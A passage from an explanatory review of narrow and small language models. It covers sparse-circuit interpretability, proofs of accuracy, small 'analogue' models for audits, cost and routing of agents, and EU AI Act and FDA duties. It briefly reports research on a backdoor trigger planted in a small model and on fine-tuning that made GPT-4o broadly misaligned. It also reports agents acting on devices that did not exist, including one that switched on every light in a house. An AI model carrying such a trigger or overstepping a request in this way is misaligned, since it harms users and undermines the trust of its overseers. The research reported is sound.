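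They then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes (neurons and similar small units) to keep, balancing accuracy against the number of nodes. It froze all other nodes at their average values over the training text, so they carried no information about the current program. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

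These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model (one without the limit on connections) that predicted ordinary code equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuit was also necessary.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another represents its type. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

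Another circuit helps determine whether the model closes one or two square brackets. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even with the whole network running, and so did dense models of similar ability. Tests on short lists alone would not have revealed this failure.

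Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each.

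### Whether the circuits are real

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and again found that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits. About 10 nodes were enough to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense word a probability of about 95%, although the model had no reason to learn this rule.

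Some circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new sentences. In one test, when the two people in a sentence had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits probably chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, a shortcut that worked on the sentences used to select them.

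Drori set unused nodes to zero rather than to their average values, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The criticism concerns the method of finding circuits, not sparse training. It also applies less to Gao and colleagues' bracket result, because they confirmed the predicted failure in the full model. An auditor should probably ask for the same kind of confirmation before relying on any circuit.

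Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, which doesn't rely on circuits, also gave better results for sparse models. They found a reliable rule for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model. Even in the best case, most nonzero weights remain unexplained.

Another approach is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons, then used them to predict which passages would activate each neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for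 guessing. In a dense layer trained to imitate a sparse one, each neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

Because the working parts of this model are known, researchers can also use it to check inspection tools. Korznikov and colleagues compared the model's true neurons with the features that two such tools found. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the better tool averaged 0.71 and the other, a sparse autoencoder, averaged 0.47. An auditor who uses such tools on an ordinary model cannot see errors like these.

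Deleting weights after training doesn't have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), researchers removed at least 70% of the weights from image-recognition transformers. The circuits behind the models' decisions contained fewer weights but no fewer nodes, and on average they took up a larger share of the network. Pruning a general model for one task therefore may not make it easier to inspect.

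### Proofs based on an explanation

If people understand how a network works, they may be able to prove how often it is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a toy task. A one-layer transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all.

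They found that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies whatever it attends to. This explanation shortens the proof. For the sequence 9, 4, 30, 12, for example, it is enough to check simpler sequences made from the largest number (30), the last number (12) and one of the others. If the network is right on all of those, it must also be right on the original. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. These are the averages for three of them:

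| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking even those one by one | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The network's calculations include small irregularities that mostly cancel in practice. If nobody can explain why they cancel, the proof must assume they add up in the most harmful way. In one case, this made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle in larger networks, where errors pass through more layers.

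Random testing would give a tighter bound on this task. A network with 99.92% accuracy would fail about two of 3,000 random tests, which supports a claim of at least 99.7% or 99.8% accuracy with 95% confidence. The proof's bound is certain, though, because it covers every possible input instead of a sample. It still counts all inputs equally, so 95.3% average accuracy doesn't rule out complete failure on a few inputs that someone might seek out.

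Later work is still far from bounding the error rate of a working language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation improved the bound for networks that learned a type of algebra, but people had to write each proof by hand. The paper proposes building proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks activity in several layers into shared features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, about 1/90 the size of a 3-billion-parameter model, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

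A more limited goal is to prove that a mechanism found on one input also works on all nearby inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows this for an attention mechanism in up to four layers of an artificial transformer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both proofs of accuracy and verified circuits remain limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. For the claims model, random tests are still the only practical way to get a numerical bound on the error rate.

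### Small stand-ins for large models

A small model might also help people audit a large one they can't access. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also publish the weights of a small analogue. The analogue would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, be trained on the same data and be distilled from the large model. The laboratory would have one to three months to release it.

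They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analogue would cost about $93,000, including 5,700 hours of computing for the main training, which seems too low. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, 5,700 hours is enough to train on about 170 billion tokens, while recent small models typically train on more than 1.5 trillion. Training on 1.5 trillion tokens would raise the cost of the main training alone to about $600,000, and using all of a frontier model's data would cost more. Either cost would still be a small part of a frontier laboratory's budget.

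The proposal depends on findings carrying over from the analogue to the large model. In the main experiment cited for it, researchers planted a behavior in a half-billion-parameter model, and a trigger phrase set it off almost every time. They found a change to the model's activations that suppressed the behavior, then translated that change for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with the same planted behavior. The trigger then worked less than 5% of the time in the larger models. In another experiment, changes found in Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters worked as well in an 8-billion-parameter Llama as changes found directly in that model.

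The larger models in these experiments were at most about eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas an original would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analogue. The proposal's four authors all work at the AI company Martian, and one of them also led the first experiment.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that the trade-off between simpler features and accurate reconstruction looked much the same in models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, and a learned translation between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type also changed which mark the dense model chose, although a similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

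These results suggest that methods carry over from small models to large ones better than conclusions about how a particular model behaves. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, insecure code consistently misaligned only the two largest models, so an 8-billion-parameter analogue might have looked safe. An analogue would also store far fewer obscure facts, including dangerous ones. If auditors find a problem in the analogue, they have good reason to look for it in the large model, but a clean result is weak evidence that the large model is safe.

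Outsiders couldn't complete the work alone either, because translating a change from one model to another generally requires access to the internals of both. The laboratory would have to apply the outsiders' findings to the large model and report whether they worked.

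## Cost, oversight and legal duties in deployment

Many companies would use a narrow model inside an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan steps, choose tools and write text or code. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these calls are repetitive and need only a small part of a frontier model's capabilities. An agent could therefore use small models by default and call a large one only for general reasoning or open-ended conversation.

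"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" states that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. It supports this range with a survey and three web articles rather than its own measurements. It also estimates the share of large-model calls that specialized small models could reliably replace in three open agent frameworks: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen.

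These percentages are informed guesses. Belcak and colleagues listed what each framework uses a language model for and judged which of those uses a small model could handle, but they didn't run the frameworks with small models. They work at NVIDIA, and their evidence includes NVIDIA's own small models and serving software. NVIDIA sells chips for both small and frontier models, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit it commercially.

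### What the saving leaves out

Suppose all calls cost the same and a company moves a share *r* of them to a model that is *k* times cheaper. Its new bill, as a share of the old one, is

1 − *r* + *r* ÷ *k*

If 60% of calls move to a model 20 times cheaper, the bill falls to 43% of the original: 40% for the calls that stay on the large model and 3% for those that move. Even a free small model would only bring it down to 40%, because the other calls still go to the large model. Across the full range of Belcak and colleagues' estimates, the new bill is between 32% and 64% of the old one.

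*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the five kinds of call that a home-automation agent makes. The kind that turns a request into commands for particular devices accounted for 81% of spending on hosted models, because each prompt lists every device in the building, but it was not the kind that most needed a frontier model. A 12-billion-parameter model on a local machine got 95.7% of these calls right, compared with 99.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

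The saving also has to cover the cost of making the small model. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for fine-tuning. A company that already runs a larger model can record that model's decisions and train the small model on them. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, did this for a program that decides whether to offer a home-care shift to each worker, using 11,621 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Wang estimates that the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model costs $0.19 to $0.38 per 1,000 decisions, compared with at least $1.90 for GPT-5.4-nano.

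At those prices, the small model saves about $1.60 per 1,000 decisions. If data preparation, training and testing cost $10,000 (an invented figure), the company would recover it after about 6 million decisions. That is feasible for home-care agencies, since filling one shift can take up to 1,000 decisions. An insurer that sorts 10,000 claims a month would need more than 50 years to recover the same amount.

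Wang's price also applies only to a chip that is always busy, and an idle chip still costs money. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the energy that a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses on an NVIDIA B300. Each token took 994 millijoules with one user and 347 with sixteen. They are designing a rival chip, so they have a reason to emphasize the waste, but Belcak and colleagues also concede that hardware running a specialist model is harder to keep busy. They add that cost comparisons often leave out the staff needed to run it. Small models also do not always run on small machines. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers served on eight data-center chips to keep responses fast.

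A company that has just paid to replace a large model may find that the large model's price has dropped. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that AI companies had begun to compete on cost.

### Checking and handing on failed cases

A small model also needs testing after the company installs it. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) describes 14 fine-tuned models that extract merchants' names from bank transactions. Moving them to a commercial serving platform lowered their average F1 score by less than a point. But two models from one family lost 2.7 and 5.1 points, which tests on the developer's own machine would have missed.

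When the model fails in use, something has to notice and hand the case on. Small models predict their own success badly, so this often takes a separate checker that runs on every request. If the small model costs *s* per request, the checker *v* and the large model *L*, and the checker rejects a share *f* of the answers, the average cost is

*s* + *v* + *f* × *L*

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports a 2.19-fold saving from such a system. Leaving the checker's cost out of the calculation would have inflated the saving to 2.70-fold. The large model was right 97.88% of the time overall but only 94.12% on the cases handed to it, which were harder. Using the overall figure for those cases would have overstated the whole system's accuracy by almost a percentage point.

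If people check the answers, their time can cost far more than either model. A minute of work at $30 an hour costs 50 cents, over 250 times the cost of one of Wang's decisions with GPT-5.4-nano. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) includes such costs and finds that when models aren't adapted to the task, a more expensive one can be cheaper overall. It also finds that a badly planned system can cost more than having people do the work.

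### Routing among specialists

A company could also combine many narrow models. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose "expert orchestration", in which "judge" models score the available models on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality. A "router" uses these scores, the user's priorities and the price of each model to choose where to send a request. It may also split a request, for example by having one model write a plan, another review it and several others carry it out. Six of the paper's ten authors work at Martian, which develops model routing.

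They argue that specialists are easier to test and repair than one general model, because each handles fewer kinds of input and a fix in one doesn't disturb the others. Reviewers could inspect the work between steps, and the company could replace a part it doesn't trust. This is an advantage. If the claims system gives a customer bad legal advice, a log showing which model wrote the advice makes the fault much easier to find.

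However, the specialist models may be less narrow than they look. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many will be modified versions of general models, so an auditor must still check what else each one can do. Specialists built from the same general model may also share its flaws. The judges and the router need testing too, since a poor judge will send requests to the wrong model.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router that always picked the best model for each question could make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost. In practice, routers can only predict which model will do best. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between faster and more powerful models, users complained, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had to fix faulty routing. OpenAI later stopped automatically sending free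 users' harder questions to the stronger model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

### Measured results from 2026

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a router, from an eight-week pilot in a customer-service department. The system handled about 5,000 requests a day and chose among four models. It cost 58% less than sending every request to the most expensive model, originally GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old and costly by then. Two experts judged 2.6% of 500 answers unacceptable, compared with 1.8% for the baseline. That difference would mean 40 more unacceptable answers a day, but it could be due to chance, since 2.6% of 500 is only 13 answers.

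In benchmark tests, 42% of the system's quality problems involved multi-step reasoning. The router processed only the question, not the document it referred to, so it couldn't estimate the task's difficulty. The pilot revealed two problems that the benchmark had missed: errors in scanned documents and references to earlier parts of a conversation. The developers also had to recalibrate the system every week. Guo and colleagues estimate that the system would save nothing if the most expensive model cost only about 25 times as much as the cheapest. Belcak and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 times, so routing can use up the whole saving.

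Savings in deployment can be much smaller than offline tests suggest. *CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the software company Workday that recommends reports to financial analysts and gives only some requests extra computation. In offline tests, it used 40% to 50% fewer tokens in the expensive stage than a system that sends every request there. In a live trial of more than a month, the total bill fell by about 10%.

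Their tests also show that passing a hard case to a language model doesn't always help. On public shopping data, a conventional method for ranking products scored 0.507 on a scale from 0 to 1 for people with only one recorded purchase. Adding a language model lowered the score to 0.356, and giving that model three attempts lowered it to 0.337. More computation didn't help because the model had too little information about these shoppers.

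Kasnesis and colleagues had the best result for small models in a working system. They used a frontier model only for planning and writing code, and local models for everything else. This version completed 39 of 43 requests in a real building. A version that used Claude Sonnet 5 for every call completed the same number, and the mixed version spent only 28% as much on hosted models. With only local models, the system completed 35. One person judged the results, knowing which version was running, and the costs leave out the local machine, which came from an NVIDIA grant.

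Some failures appeared only when the whole system ran, so auditing each part separately would not have found them. In two cases the frontier model wrote correct code, but a fault in the surrounding software made the code always read zero. Another part couldn't reach its language model and returned a statistical summary without any warning. When a user asked for the lights to come on whenever the living-room door opened, the system that used only Claude Sonnet 5 switched on every light in the house. The building had no door sensor, and in offline tests the same model had never acted on a missing device.

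A filter on the output wouldn't catch every error. One of the small models acted on 87% of requests for devices that the building didn't have. Across all the models, 76% of the commands issued in response to such requests named a different device that did exist, so a filter that only checks whether the device exists would have let them through.

A model can be more accurate overall and still make more errors of one kind. Measured against a professional scheduler's judgments, Wang's home-care model was 88.8% accurate, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5.4-nano. But it approved 27% of the workers the scheduler would have rejected, while GPT-5.4-nano approved 20%. Wang tested the home-care model only on recorded decisions and had not yet put it into service.

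The largest saving was measured on a benchmark, not in a deployment. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted the instructions for banking tasks to each model, and one version also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes the developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

### Choosing an arrangement

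A company may have reasons besides cost to run a small model. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports that one company chose a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model over a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to lower costs, control response times and protect itself in case OpenAI withdrew its model.

A fine-tuned model is slower to change than a prompted one, though. An early version of the home-care program approved only 2 of 49 workers for a shift, and adding one line to the prompt raised that to 40. The same correction in a fine-tuned model could take new data and another round of training and testing. Wang therefore recommends using a large model to settle how the program should behave before fine-tuning.

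| | One frontier model | A narrow small model for each task | Specialists with a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Usually best on hard or unfamiliar cases | Can match a frontier model on a well-defined task with enough examples | Can come close to a frontier model if the router chooses well |
| Adaptability | A new prompt may be enough | A new rule may need new data and training | The company can replace one part but must retest the whole |
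| Cost | High per call, little to set up | Low per call at high volume, plus training and idle hardware | Lower per call, minus the cost of routing, checking and second attempts |
| Data control | Data usually goes to an outside provider | Data can stay on the company's machines | Depends on every model the router can reach |
| Auditability | Outside auditors usually see only prompts and answers | Auditors can get the weights and a defined set of inputs | Good records for each part, but failures can arise between parts |
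| Models to oversee (ten tasks) | 1 | 10 | 10, plus the router and any judges |

The drawback in the last row can offset much of what a company gains in auditability. Ten models need ten sets of tests, and retraining a model makes its tests out of date. If any model can pass work to any other, there are also 45 pairs whose interactions could go wrong.

### Legal duties for modified and narrow models

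The European Union's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. These duties apply because of what the models can do. The duties for an AI system depend mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states in instructions and marketing. When an insurer builds a claims system on another company's model, that company normally keeps the model duties and the insurer takes on the system duties, as PPC Land explains.

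An insurer that fine-tunes the model could become a model provider as well. The European Commission says this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Freshfields explains that if the insurer can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

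Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Wang's run of about a billion tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model took around 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower fallback threshold is about 700 times as high. A company that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its changes and the new training data. The test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model however much training they receive, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

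Computation is a convenient test, but it poorly measures how much a model's behavior has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples. A company could do the same to its own model without taking on any of a model provider's duties. The Commission has based its enforcement on its guidelines since August 2, 2026, though they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

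System duties can apply however little the company changed the model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not sorting claims by category. If the insurer started using its claims model to set health premiums, it would need to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate, even if the weights stayed the same. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

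Medical-device regulators have long approved products for a stated use. A manufacturer might ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize software that flags possible strokes on adults' brain scans, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. The manufacturer has to provide evidence that the software works for that purpose, on those patients. Selling it for children, or as a replacement for the radiologist, would normally require new evidence and another authorization.

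The FDA authorizes a medical device for a particular use, which suits narrow models because they are easier to test on representative cases. Retraining can also fit this approach, because the FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and changes within the plan don't need a new application. But authorization doesn't limit what the model can do, and doctors may generally use an authorized device for purposes the FDA never reviewed.
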